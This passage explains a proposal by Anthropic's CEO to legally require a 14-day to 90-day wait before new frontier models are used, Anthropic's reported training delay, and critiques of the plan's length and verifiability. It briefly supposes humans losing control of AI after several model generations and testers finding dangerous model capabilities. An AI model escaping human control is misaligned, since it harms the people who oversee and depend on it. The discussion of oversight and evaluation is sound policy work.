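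Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with significantly greater capabilities. An agency could then extend the wait substantially. He argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Besides this wait, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the main argument for a law that covers every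 company.

Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is far too short. He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, the waits would delay this by only 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may be endangering the world should accept a longer delay whatever its competitors do. But his calculation counts only the delay. The benefit could be much larger if testers found a dangerous fault in the first 14 days and Anthropic then stopped using the model.

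Tech Trenches objects, more practically, that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Better training data, for example, could make a model both safer and more capable. It also complains that outsiders can't confirm the dates of Anthropic's training delay, but accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could check the 14-day wait if they could see which projects used the model. Such access seems possible, since METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff.

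Two weeks is enough to run many automated tests and to watch a small group of employees use the model. But reviewers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities, and only the 60-to-90-day wait is that long. Anthropic could make its experiment more useful by stating before each wait which tests it will run and which results would lead it to wait longer.
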